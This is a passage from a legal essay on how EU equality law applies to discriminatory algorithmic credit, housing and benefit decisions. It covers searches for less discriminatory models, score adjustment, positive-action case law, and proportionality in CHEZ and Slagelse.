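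The lender may also argue that the search is too difficult. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding out whether a better classifier exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But they also show that a firm with full information about its applicants can quickly get very close to the least discriminatory classifier. The lender therefore cannot rely on this difficulty if the claimant has to show a significant improvement rather than just any improvement.

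How long to search is a fair question, because one more model might always turn out better. Hays and colleagues treat it as a problem of when to stop. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. The firm may stop once the expected reduction from the next model is no more than

γ = c/b

If a model costs €200 to train and the firm values a one-percentage-point reduction in disparity at €10,000, it can stop when it expects the next model to reduce disparity by less than 0.02 points. The firm cannot know that expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues provide an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. The firm could show the result to a court. In their tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than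 ten. If so few models are enough, the cost of training is a weak excuse for most lenders. The value placed on reducing disparity is more contentious, since a firm that cares little about disparity could set it low and stop at once. A court would have to decide what the reduction is worth to the people affected.

Claimants can also abuse a search for alternatives. Once the lender has made its decisions, a rejected applicant's expert could propose a rule that approves every new applicant and exactly those past borrowers who repaid. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how an alternative could reasonably be expected to perform on people outside the data used to design it. They would judge whether the firm did wrong using only the data it had before it deployed the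 model. That is fair for past decisions, but under *Seymour-Smith* a measure must remain justified while it is in use, and a lender that learns of a better model has less excuse for using the old one in future decisions.

In the United States, the claimant usually has to produce a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues want firms to make a reasonable search for one before deployment, because a rejected applicant lacks the data and money to do so. EU law is already closer to their proposal, since the organisation has to justify its practice. A lender that has compared no other models will struggle to show that the one it uses is necessary.

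The more serious limit is that the search relies on measured accuracy. In case 1, the corrected model scores only 95% across both groups when tested against the old records, while the faulty one scores 100%. A developer who considers only models within 2% of the best would therefore reject the corrected one. Developers still need to check the labels before searching among models.

### Human review and doing without a model

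Some disadvantages affect a small, identifiable group whose circumstances the data do not capture. In 2020 the British government automatically calculated pandemic grants for self-employed people as 80% of their average profits over the previous three years. Women who had taken maternity leave in that time received less. Hacker suggests what he calls a simple fix, in which applicants report that they were on maternity leave and officials work out their past profits by hand. The government had already made a similar arrangement for deciding eligibility, so it is difficult to argue that his suggestion was impracticable.

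A lender could do the same for applicants who have just started a job, by asking whether they are returning from parental leave. An online shop that needs instant decisions could offer the review only to people the model refuses, so that everyone else still gets an immediate answer. The review works because the applicant supplies a fact the model lacks. A reviewer who sees only the score and the same features has little to add, and may just accept the score, as staff often do.

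The last alternative is to drop the model. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that a search for a less discriminatory *algorithm* should not replace a search for less discriminatory *alternatives*, which may include giving up algorithmic decisions altogether. In the earlier example, a lender's model was 84% accurate and a rule about missed payments was 83% accurate. If the rule disadvantages far fewer women and the extra percentage point saves the lender next to nothing, the model is hard to defend as necessary. But loan officers with full discretion may discriminate more than the model did, so the organisation has to compare the actual disparities rather than assume that people are fairer.

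### Moving the scores

An organisation can change a model's output instead of the model itself. Meike Zehlike, Hacker and Emil Wiedemann developed a method for this based on optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that looks for the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. As Hacker and colleagues describe it, the method first calculates a common distribution, the barycentre, which lies as close as possible to the score distributions of all the groups. It then moves each group's scores towards the barycentre by a proportion θ, between 0 and 1.

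For a single score and groups of equal size, the barycentre is easy to find. Its median is the average of the groups' medians, its 90th percentile is the average of their 90th percentiles, and so on. If x is a person's original score and T(x) is the barycentre's score at the same percentile, the new score is

x′ = (1 − θ)x + θT(x)

Let two groups of equal size have scores with the same spread and means of 70 and 60. The barycentre then has a mean of 65:

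| θ | Mean of group A | Mean of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 65 | 65 |

At θ = 0.5, everyone in A loses 2.5 points and everyone in B gains 2.5. This preserves the order within each group but can change how people in A rank against people in B. Someone in A with 66 points falls to 63.5, below someone in B who rises from 64 to 66.5. At θ = 1 the two distributions coincide, so any threshold selects the same share of each group. Hacker and colleagues observe that it would then be very hard to find indirect discrimination.

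The method keeps changes to the scores as small as possible for a given θ, and the organisation can set a different θ for a particularly disadvantaged subgroup. It needs several hundred people in each group, so it suits a bank better than an employer with twelve applicants. It also assumes that the original scores are roughly right. Hacker and colleagues would choose a low θ when the scores are reliable and the decision should reward merit, and a higher one if the scores may be biased or access to basic resources is at stake.

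The method repairs faulty training only crudely. Suppose the real means are 70 for group A and 65 for group B, and faulty labels have lowered everyone in B by five points. Setting θ at 0.5 restores the correct five-point gap, but the means become 67.5 and 62.5, each 2.5 points too low. If the lender keeps its old threshold, it will refuse sound applicants in A and still refuse some in B, so it must also lower the threshold. If the faulty labels affected only some members of B, no uniform shift will correct everyone's score, because people whose records were correct get the same increase as people whose records were wrong.

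### Compliance or positive action

This kind of adjustment treats people differently according to their group, which looks like direct discrimination against those who lose points. Hacker and colleagues argue that modifying a selection procedure, including its scores, must generally be lawful if using the procedure unchanged would be unjustified discrimination. Otherwise, they argue, complying with one part of equality law would force organisations to break another.

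Changing a disparity that the organisation could have justified, by contrast, may be positive action, meaning a measure that favours a disadvantaged group to bring about equality in practice. The directives allow member states to adopt or keep such measures but do not require them to. Weerts and colleagues note that some national laws on positive action do not cover the private sector, so a bank may not be permitted to take it, whatever its motives.

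The Court has limited positive action in a series of cases about jobs for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a post as section manager, and the woman got it because women were under-represented at that pay grade. The Court held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went too far. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule with a saving clause, which allowed an equally qualified man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a policy that let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

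Automatic score adjustment fits these rulings poorly. If the scores measure merit correctly, the person with 64 points who overtakes the person with 66 is less qualified, and nobody has assessed either of them individually. Weerts and colleagues think a tie-break could be lawful. An employer might treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, as equally qualified and then prefer the under-represented group, while allowing a person to make exceptions. They ask whether a court would accept that scores of 0.90 and 0.92 are equal. A court should accept this if the model's margin of error is larger than the difference, but the employer would need evidence of that margin.

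The Court was more lenient in *Badeck* (2000), which concerned rules in the German state of Hesse that set aside training places and a share of job interviews for women. Those rules gave women better chances to compete but did not decide who was hired. Hacker and colleagues infer that changing the training data or the training process may be easier to justify than changing finished scores. But they doubt that this distinction makes sense, because adjusting scores has a precisely defined result, whereas earlier changes can overshoot.

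Their doubt is justified, because *Badeck* distinguishes between stages in the selection of people, not stages in software development. Using a model only to choose whom to interview resembles the rules in *Badeck*, even if the employer adjusts the model's finished scores. If an employer uses a model to make the final appointment, changing its training data affects who gets the job as directly as changing its scores would.

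For large numbers of decisions, Hacker and colleagues propose an "attenuated Marschall standard". The organisation could adjust scores automatically, and a person would examine only cases with special features, such as a single parent who would suffer hardship if they lost out. This approach is practical, but in *Marschall* the Court asked for an objective assessment of every candidate, and it has not said that examining only the difficult cases is enough. Hacker expects that favouring an under-represented group during selection will be justified mainly for basic goods such as schooling, and only in exceptional cases for credit or jobs.

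### The argument that corrections are not positive action

Weerts and colleagues object that lawyers are too quick to classify corrections to a model as positive action. Calling a correction preferential treatment assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral, which they think is often wrong. If managers underrated women, a model trained on their ratings gives men an unfair advantage, and removing that advantage is not preferential treatment. So far, this agrees with Hacker's position on biased training.

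They go further for models that are less accurate for one group, even if the labels are sound. If oversampling makes a model more accurate for a minority and no less accurate for the majority, nobody is treated less favourably, so the oversampling does not need to be justified as positive action. They would sometimes even let a model use a protected ground as a feature. For example, heart disease can present differently in women, so a clinical model that uses a patient's sex may diagnose both sexes better.

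Similarly, the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether adjusting its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The Institute said that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures.

Sargeant and Magnusson cite a stricter view from a UK Supreme Court judgment. Lord Phillips said that a policy directly favouring one racial group discriminates against everyone outside it, and Lady Hale added that good motives are no defence. A judge who followed this closely might reject any adjustment that depends on an applicant's ethnic origin, even one meant to correct an error.

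Weerts and colleagues have the better argument for most of the measures in this section. Correcting a false record gives a borrower only what she should have had. Choosing model Q over model P does not treat any applicant differently because of sex, since Q applies the same formula to everyone. The argument is much weaker for shifting all the scores in case 2, where the records are right and a lender cannot approve 800 people in B without including 100 who will default. Weerts and colleagues partly accept this. They compare separate thresholds for men and women to quotas, and doubt that the Court would allow corrections that put group balance before merit.

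In the earlier mixed case, 750 people in B would repay, but the lender has recorded only 700 of them correctly. Finding the other 50 and raising approvals to 750 is compliance. Approving 800 people, to match A, would require national law to permit positive action. A lender that can correct its records should do so before adjusting anyone's score, because the correction helps the people harmed by the error and raises no question of preferential treatment.

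### Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

An organisation can do none of this unless it can find out how its model treats each group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this difficult for ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, because it forbids organisations to process such sensitive data unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so an employer can test for a disparity between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

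The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception that let only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They could do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they had corrected the bias.

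*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, widened the exception. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the rule is now in a new Article 4a. It also covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The processing must still be strictly necessary and subject to appropriate safeguards. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported that the EU's data protection authorities had supported the purpose of the proposed reform but warned that it must not lower the protection of personal data.

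Article 4a of the AI Act matters for necessity because an alternative counts only if the organisation could have used it. Previously, an employer that had bought a CV screener could say that the Act gave it no right to test the tool for ethnic bias. That excuse is now much weaker because Article 4a permits such tests, although it does not require them.

The "strictly necessary" test also makes some corrections easier to justify than others. A developer who retrains a model needs ethnic data about past cases and can delete them afterwards. A lender that adjusts scores by optimal transport needs the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as it uses the scores. If retraining would remove the bias equally well, the lender will find it hard to show that it must keep asking applicants for their ethnic origin.

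## Weighing the harm against the aim

Suppose a lender has passed every step so far. Its records are right, its model predicts defaults well in both groups, and no equally effective alternative exists. It still refuses more people in B than in A, because more people in B would default. On the wording of the directives, the lender has justified its practice, but a court may still weigh the harm against the aim. This weighing is the main remaining obstacle to justifying an accurate model that reflects unequal ground truth.

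When Tobler described this step in 2022, she illustrated it with a single case under the two directives of 2000. That case was *CHEZ*.

### Electricity meters out of reach

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ put all the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's own property. Nikolova believed the company was overcharging her, but to check, she had to either ask it to send a vehicle with a lifting platform or pay for a second meter.

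In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the company said that people in the district had damaged meters, tampered with them and made illegal connections. It wanted to stop fraud, protect people from injury and keep the supply reliable. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted these aims but required the company to prove that the unlawful conduct had occurred and on what scale, and to explain why a major risk remained so many years later. The company could not simply call the problem "common knowledge", as it seemed to have done in Bulgaria after withdrawing its requests for an expert report and witnesses.

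The Court thought the pylons probably did prevent tampering. The Bulgarian court had to decide whether they were necessary, or whether milder methods would also work in these districts. A 2015 post on the blog EU Law Analysis by one of Nikolova's lawyers gives some evidence that milder methods would work. EVN, a rival supplier that had lowered its meters in another mostly Roma district, said customers there paid 95% of charges.

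In paragraph 123 the Court said that if no other measure were as effective, the Bulgarian court would have to ask whether the disadvantages were disproportionate to the aims, and whether the practice unduly harmed the legitimate interests of the district's residents. They had an interest in getting electricity without offensive or stigmatising treatment, and in monitoring how much they used. The Court also told the Bulgarian court to consider that the company had imposed the practice on everyone in the district for years, even though most residents had apparently done nothing unlawful and were not responsible for those who had.

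The Court added that the company seemingly could not justify the practice on these criteria, but it left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. That court never had to decide, because the company first agreed with a Bulgarian organisation to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group.

### The Danish public housing law

Ten years later, the Court weighed harm against aim again in a case about public housing. Its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), describes the Danish Law on Public Housing, which classes an area as a "vulnerable residential area" if it meets at least two of four criteria on unemployment, crime, education and income. If "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have also made up more than half of the area's residents for five years, it becomes a "transformation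 area", which the law used to call a "hard ghetto". The law requires only transformation areas to reduce public family housing to at most 40% of all homes by 2030. Housing associations do this by selling, demolishing or converting buildings, and end tenants' leases in the process.

Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen sued, and a Danish court referred their cases to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Slagelse*, decided on 18 December 2025, the Court left the Danish court to determine whether the law discriminated directly and explained how to assess indirect discrimination if it did not. It held that a measure can disadvantage several ethnic groups at once and still discriminate indirectly. This weakens the defence a lender could base on *Jyske Finans*, although country of birth alone still does not establish ethnic origin.

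Denmark aimed to promote social cohesion and integrate people from outside the EU. The Court accepted this aim and gave member states broad discretion in pursuing it. But it held that integration cannot justify applying the law to citizens of EU states, including Danes. This exception is large because most of the people affected were Danish citizens, as López Zurita (2026) notes in *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*. Denmark also could not claim to be improving access to housing, since people could lose their homes under its plans.

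The Court accepted that development plans can in principle promote cohesion, but it told the Danish court to check whether Denmark had evidence that reducing public family housing did so. It also doubted that Denmark was pursuing the aim consistently, because the law does not impose such plans on vulnerable areas, which have at least similar social problems. Denmark evidently dealt with the problems in those areas by other means.

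Even if the law passed these tests and no milder measure were as effective, the Danish court would have to weigh the harm against the aim. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has published the relevant paragraphs in English in *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* (2025). Article 7 of the Charter protects respect for the home (paragraph 166). A court must assess how serious the interference with that right is and check that the aim is important enough to match it (paragraph 168). The Court of Justice calls losing one's home "a most extreme form of interference" (paragraph 170). Authorities usually have considerable latitude in housing policy, but they have less where a right is crucial to a person's identity, relationships and secure place in the community (paragraph 171).

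The Court told the Danish court to consider whether the tenants belonged to a socially disadvantaged group and what they needed as a result. Denmark's duty to rehouse them could reduce the harm, but only if it worked in practice and the new homes suited the families. The Danish court also had to consider that some families had lived lawfully in their homes for many years.

In November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court decided a separate case about the same law, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), and held that the "non-Western" criterion discriminated neither directly nor indirectly. The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration*, a Reuters report, explains that a housing association in Helsingør had ended 91 leases to keep an area from becoming a "hard ghetto". The court found no evidence that particular ethnic groups had suffered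 a disadvantage, so the association had nothing to justify. Weighing the harm against the aim therefore cannot help claimants who are unable to prove a disadvantage first. The tenants' lawyer objected that the judges had looked more at the law's wording than at how it worked in practice.

### Reactions to the judgment

De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, welcome the Court's weighing of harm against aim in *Slagelse*, which they say it had not commonly done before. They also think it could matter later, because Denmark might drop the "non-Western" criterion and select the same districts by social and economic indicators alone. A model trained to find districts with social problems could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

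They mainly criticise the Court for leaving open whether such measures might sometimes be proportionate. They argue that the policy rests on stigmatising poor and racialised communities, and that a court cannot assess it properly while ignoring that. In *When Context Disappears*, Atalay (2026) argues that the Court treated the loss of homes and the stigma as separate harms, although the stigma helped Denmark justify privatising public housing. She fears that governments will now use housing policy against minorities in the name of cohesion. Greco, in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU*, calls the judgment a missed opportunity, and López Zurita wanted the Court to be clearer and defer less to the national court.

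The complaint about stigma is well founded, because the Court put stigma first among the interests to weigh in *CHEZ* but discussed it only under direct discrimination in *Slagelse*. The complaint that the Court left room for a proportionate measure is less convincing as an objection to weighing itself, because a test that no measure could pass would be a prohibition. It is a stronger objection to the Court's reluctance to call the Danish law direct discrimination.

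### What weighing adds for an accurate model

Weighing allows a court to consider slightly less effective alternatives, which a strict reading of "necessary" excludes. In the earlier example, a lender that raised its threshold from 20% to 25% accepted another 50 men and 120 women. Suppose 132 of these 170 people would repay and 38 would default. At the earlier figures of €500 earned per repaid loan and €2,000 lost per default, the lender would gain €66,000 and lose €76,000, so the higher threshold would cost it €10,000.

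The higher threshold is therefore not equally effective, and the lender can argue that it needs the lower one. A court weighing the harm can compare the lender's €10,000 saving with the effect on the 132 sound borrowers whom the lower threshold excludes. The lender saves about €76 for each of them. Whether that justifies refusing them depends on what they wanted the money for.

The lender may argue that it did not cause the difference in repayment, and that *Bilka* does not require it to make up for disadvantages that begin elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument against a general duty to lend at a loss. But the electricity company had not caused the tampering either, and the Court still objected to making innocent residents bear the burden of preventing it.

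Accurate models also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example based on Chouldechova's equation, the lender refused 300 people in B, and 120 of them would have repaid, even though every label was correct. Those 120 resemble the residents of Gizdova mahala who had never tampered with a meter.

The comparison with CHEZ has limits, because the company treated everyone in the district alike, while a model distinguishes between applicants. How far it does so depends on its features. If a model lowers an applicant's score because she missed three payments, the lender is relying on her own record. If it lowers her score because people in her street often default, the lender is relying on her neighbours' records, which is much closer to what the company did in CHEZ. A court could reasonably find the second model harder to justify, even if both are equally accurate.

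Stigma will usually matter less in algorithmic decisions than it did in Dupnitsa, where everyone could see the meters. A refused borrower, for example, gets a private letter. Stigma would matter more if a model repeatedly sent fraud inspectors to the same Roma neighbourhood.

### A boat, a home and a subsistence benefit

Suppose A and B are now ethnic groups, so Directive 2000/43 applies to loans, housing and social security. Three organisations use models with the figures from the Chouldechova example. Of 1,000 people in each group, each model refuses 200 in A, 80 of them wrongly, and 300 in B, 120 of them wrongly. Assume also that a wrong approval costs each organisation the same amount.

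| Decision | What a wrongly refused person loses | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to buy a sailing boat | The boat, or some time while saving for it | Another lender |
| Renewal of a tenancy, based on predicted rent arrears | A home | A suitable alternative home |
| A subsistence benefit, based on predicted ineligibility | Money for food and rent | Continued payment while an official checks |

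The disparity and accuracy are identical in all three cases, so the earlier steps could have the same result in each. A court should probably accept the boat lender's model. Its refusals inconvenience 120 sound borrowers in B but leave nobody in need, and the lender would suffer real losses without it.

The landlord has a much weaker case. It would put 120 people in B out of their homes even though they would have paid the rent. After *Slagelse*, a court would have to treat each loss of a home as extremely serious, and preventing some arrears is unlikely to outweigh that. A landlord that uses the same model to choose new tenants has a stronger case, because the tenants in *Slagelse* already had homes to lose. But being refused a flat is still far worse than being refused a boat, especially for someone with nowhere else to live.

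The Court has not yet weighed the harm of a model that stops subsistence benefits. Such payments may be all that a family has to live on, and Article 34 of the Charter recognises a right to social assistance for people without sufficient resources. The reasoning about homes should therefore apply with similar force. The benefits office can avoid much of the harm by keeping up payments to people with high scores while an official checks their files. The 120 eligible people in B would then have to answer some questions but would not go hungry. This gives the office a much better justification, even though the model and its disparity stay the same.

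### Whether the reasoning reaches private companies

A private landlord or bank could object that *Slagelse* concerned a law passed by the Danish state. The Charter is addressed to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, and the passage on narrower discretion concerns public authorities. A company also has its own rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

This objection does not remove the weighing step. *CHEZ* concerned a company's own practice, and in *Slagelse* the Court cited *CHEZ* when it told the Danish court to weigh the harm. Directive 2000/43 applies to the public and private sectors. The housing associations in *Slagelse* were private non-profit bodies, as López Zurita points out, although the law required them to act.

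It is less clear whether a tenant can rely on the right to respect for the home, in Article 7 of the Charter, against a private landlord. Tobler explains that people can invoke the Charter's ban on discrimination against other private parties, but that does not settle whether they can do the same with Article 7. The better argument is that a national court must take the right to respect for the home into account when it interprets the Directive. *Slagelse* supports this by citing *Kušionová* (2014), a dispute over a private lender's security on a borrower's family home. *Slagelse* also refers to the Directive's recital on respecting private and family life in the supply of goods and services, which private firms provide too.

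A company may still find it easier than a state to justify the harm, because its customers can often go elsewhere. Nikolova could not, and the Court noted that the practice was binding, widespread and long-standing. A refusal by one of twenty lenders does limited harm if the other nineteen assess applicants differently. If all twenty buy the same credit score, they will all refuse an applicant whom the score misjudges, and each lender will find it harder to argue that the harm is minor.

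## Does the source of the disparity decide the case?

So far, a lender with faulty records has had trouble at most steps of the test, while a lender whose applicants really differ has usually had a good defence until the final weighing. Hacker predicted roughly this pattern in 2018. The prediction works much better as a guide to how cases will usually end than as a rule that the source of a disparity determines whether it is lawful.

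### The thesis and its premises

Hacker and colleagues restated the thesis in 2020. They expect organisations to find it "quite hard" to justify a disparity that comes from biased training, and easier if the disparity reflects a real difference between the groups that is relevant to the decision.

The claim about biased training has two premises: that the organisation could have avoided the fault at a reasonable cost, and that the fault makes the model worse at predicting what matters. Both usually hold, but the earlier examples included exceptions. Some faults, such as biased ratings of staff who have since left, are hard to repair however much the organisation spends, and a model can predict poorly for a small minority yet remain highly accurate overall.

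The claim about unequal ground truth assumes that the groups differ in some quality that the decision should depend on. If so, the lender refuses more people in one group because more of them would default, not because of their ethnic origin or sex.

Hacker warned in the 2018 article that the statistical basis of machine learning generally gives companies a "fast-track to justification". Courts can resist this by distinguishing between sources of the disparity, because a correlation with faulty labels proves little.

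### What Jenkins and Bilka support

Hacker and colleagues cite one paragraph from each of two judgments on part-time work to support the claim about real differences. The older is the Court of Justice's *Jenkins v Kingsgate* (1981). Kingsgate made women's clothing at a factory in Harlow, England, where it employed 35 men and 54 women. It used to pay men and women different rates. In November 1975, shortly before Britain's Equal Pay Act came into force, it equalised the full-time rates and set the part-time rate 10% lower. Five of its six part-time workers were women, and the sixth was a man who had recently retired. The company said it paid part-time workers less to discourage absenteeism, get full use out of expensive machinery and raise productivity. Jeanette Jenkins, a machinist who worked about 30 hours a week, claimed the full-time rate.

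In paragraph 12, which Hacker and colleagues cite, the Court said that the lower rate could be lawful if the employer was trying, on economic grounds that may be objectively justified, to encourage full-time work irrespective of sex. This concerns the employer's reasons and does not mention any difference between men and women. The Court mentioned such a difference only in paragraph 13, where it counts against the employer. Women had more difficulty working the minimum hours, and the Court told national judges to consider this when deciding whether anything except sex discrimination could explain the pay policy.

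The claimant, Jenkins, came closest to the wording of Hacker and colleagues in arguing that unequal pay could be justified only by "real and relevant differences which are personal to the workers concerned", such as skill or length of service. The Court did not adopt this limit, since it also accepted economic grounds. There is also an important difference between the two arguments, because Jenkins meant differences between individual workers, while Hacker and colleagues mean differences between groups.

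When the case returned to Britain, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *J P Jenkins v Kingsgate (Clothing Productions) Ltd* that an employer cannot justify lower pay simply by showing that the women work part-time.

Paragraph 36 of *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* gives the thesis somewhat more support. If the employer's measures meet a real need and are appropriate and necessary, they are not unlawful merely because they affect far more women than men. But this is true whatever the source of the disparity, and "real" describes the business's need. The Court's other holding in *Bilka*, that employers need not make up for the difficulties of workers with family duties, would have been a better authority because it concerns a disadvantage that begins outside the firm.

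*Kalliri*, the case about Greek police recruits, counts against the thesis. Men are taller and stronger than women on average, yet the Court still doubted that the height rule was justified. The case law has no separate doctrine of real differences, so the thesis has to be tested against the ordinary steps of the justification test.

### The two sources at each step

| Step | Biased training | Unequal ground truth |
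|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Usually met, unless the organisation has no genuine need to predict its target | Usually met, if the organisation needs the quality in which the groups differ |
| Appropriate | Doubtful, because some refusals do nothing for the aim | Usually met, if the model predicts the outcome within each group |
| Necessary | Usually not met if the organisation could have repaired the fault at reasonable cost | Depends on whether an equally good model would produce a smaller gap |
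| Weighing | Hard to pass, because wrongly refused people bear a harm that achieves nothing | Depends on what refused people lose and who else would accept them |

The source of the disparity matters most at the third step. When a fault causes the disparity, repairing it is an obvious alternative. Otherwise, somebody has to search for an alternative model, like Q in the earlier lending example.

The size of the disparity and the stakes of the decision matter in both columns. *Matching Code and Law* (2017), in which Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann set out their method for adjusting scores, notes that a larger disparity is harder to justify. A court could therefore reject a large disparity in housing that results from accurate predictions, and accept a small one in a less important field that results from a training fault.

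### When true statistics were no defence

Insurers have better evidence of real group differences than almost anyone else. *Injustice by Generalization*, an article on *Test-Achats*, points out that actuarial tables show men are a significantly higher risk in life insurance. In that case, a Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged a Belgian law that relied on the exception for such data in Directive 2004/113. Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court that insurers should not treat a person's sex as a risk factor (Gasteen, 2010, *Gender called into question as risk factor in insurance contracts*). The Court struck down the exception on 1 March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012 according to vLex.

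The Court reasoned that the Directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, and that an exception without a time limit worked against the aim of equal treatment. It did not find the statistics wrong.

The Court dealt with averages more directly in *X* (C-318/13) in 2014. A Finnish man received a lump sum for a lasting injury from an accident at work. Finnish law calculated such sums from the average life expectancy of the person's sex, so a woman of the same age with the same injury would have received about €280 more. Although women in Finland live longer on average, the Court held that the state could not base the payment on a generalisation about men and women, because nobody could be certain that a particular woman would outlive a particular man of her age in a comparable situation.

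Both cases concern direct discrimination, so they do not show that a real difference cannot help justify indirect discrimination. If they did, almost no insurer could price risk, since most risk factors correlate with sex to some extent.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) take an intermediate position by allowing insurers to keep using factors correlated with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right" (quoted in Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann). Mondaq's *Guidelines on the Practical Impact of the Test-Achats Judgment* gives the example of engine size, which insurers may use even though more men than women drive powerful cars.

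### Predicting accidents or predicting sex

The Commission's phrase is easier to apply with numbers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and each year 10% of the men and 6% of the women have an accident. Of these drivers, 750 men and 250 women have large engines. The same numbers of men and women subscribe to a football channel. The share of drivers who have an accident is as follows:

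| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large engine | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Small engine | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Football channel | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| No football channel | 10% | 6% | 7% |

If the insurer has only the last column, it will conclude that both features predict accidents. Both would also lead it to charge men more on average, and men do have more accidents. But channel subscribers have no more accidents than other drivers of the same sex. Subscription predicts accidents only because it helps the insurer guess who is male. A woman who subscribes would pay for a 9% risk, although the risk for women like her is 6%. In effect, the insurer would have partly restored the sex-based premium that *Test-Achats* abolished.

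Engine size is different because it predicts accidents equally well within each sex. A woman whose car has a large engine pays more because drivers of such cars have more accidents, whatever their sex.

Under a literal reading of Hacker's thesis, the football channel counts as unequal ground truth, because men and women differ in accident risk, which is relevant to a premium. The thesis should therefore be qualified so that a real difference between groups helps the organisation only to the extent that the features it uses predict the outcome within each group. Most features will fall between the two in the table, so the insurer should measure how much of their predictive power remains when it analyses men and women separately.

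*Matching Code and Law* recommends another solution for insurers whose neural network is too complex for them to identify the factors behind a score. They can "play it safe" by moving the scores of men and women closer together. This may be legally risky, since a man and a woman with the same car and record could then pay different premiums because of their sex, which Directive 2004/113 forbids. Dropping features that fail the test within each sex would avoid this problem, but men would still pay more on average.

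### When an accurate model preserves past discrimination

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell raise a different objection in their article on bias preservation. They dispute the assumption that a model is fair if it reproduces its data faithfully. They call a measure of fairness "bias preserving" if a perfectly accurate model always passes it, and "bias transforming" if such a model can fail it.

In case 2 of the lender example, where 800 people in A and 700 in B would repay, a perfectly accurate model makes no errors in either group, so it passes every test that compares error rates. It fails a test of equal approval rates because it approves 80% of A and 70% of B. A developer who checks only error rates will report that the model is fair, even if employers' past discrimination explains why fewer people in B can repay.

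Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which requires equal chances in practice as well as identical treatment. An organisation that measures fairness in a bias-preserving way should therefore have to justify the inequality it carries forward. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* adds that EU law avoids strict statistical thresholds partly because how serious a disparity is depends on its context, including whether it reflects a systemic injustice in the country concerned.

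A defender of Hacker's thesis can rely on the lender's earlier argument from *Bilka* and add that lending to people who cannot repay may harm them. Neither reply answers the narrower point that an accurate disparity still needs a justification. *Matching Code and Law*, which Hacker wrote with Zehlike and Wiedemann, accepts that point. It says that even "factually correct" scores can lead to discrimination if the quality they measure is unevenly distributed, and that organisations may still have to correct them.

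Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann borrow two opposing assumptions from computer science. The first is that scores reflect people as they really are. The second is that the groups are really equal, and any difference in their scores comes from bias or some other distortion. A lender acts on the first assumption if it sets θ, the strength of the adjustment, to 0, and on the second if it sets θ to 1.

These assumptions conflict less than they seem to. One can believe that B repays less often than A today but would repay as often in a society without discrimination. The lower repayment rate today is a reason not to approve a particular loan, while the belief about a society without discrimination is a reason to change society, and perhaps to expect more from a lender when a court weighs the harm. The objection based on past discrimination is therefore most useful at the weighing step. It does not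 show that the lender's prediction is wrong or that a less harmful model exists.

### When the organisation makes its own prediction come true

Identifying the source also requires deciding what the model should have predicted, as the health algorithm showed. Weerts and colleagues find the same ambiguity in Amazon's recruitment tool. The company had mostly hired men for technical roles. It may have misjudged female candidates, discouragement may have kept women out of technical careers and left fewer suitable applicants, or both.

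An organisation may be tempted to resolve the ambiguity in its own favour by choosing a target that its data record correctly. *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2021) mentions that employers have consistently evaluated women more negatively than men for the same performance. If an employer wants good workers and trains its model on such evaluations, the labels are wrong. Suppose the employer says instead that it wants people who will be promoted within five years, because it needs future managers. If its managers keep promoting men more readily, the model will correctly predict that women are less likely to be promoted. The disparity then reflects a real difference in promotion rates rather than a fault in the training, although the women work just as well as before.

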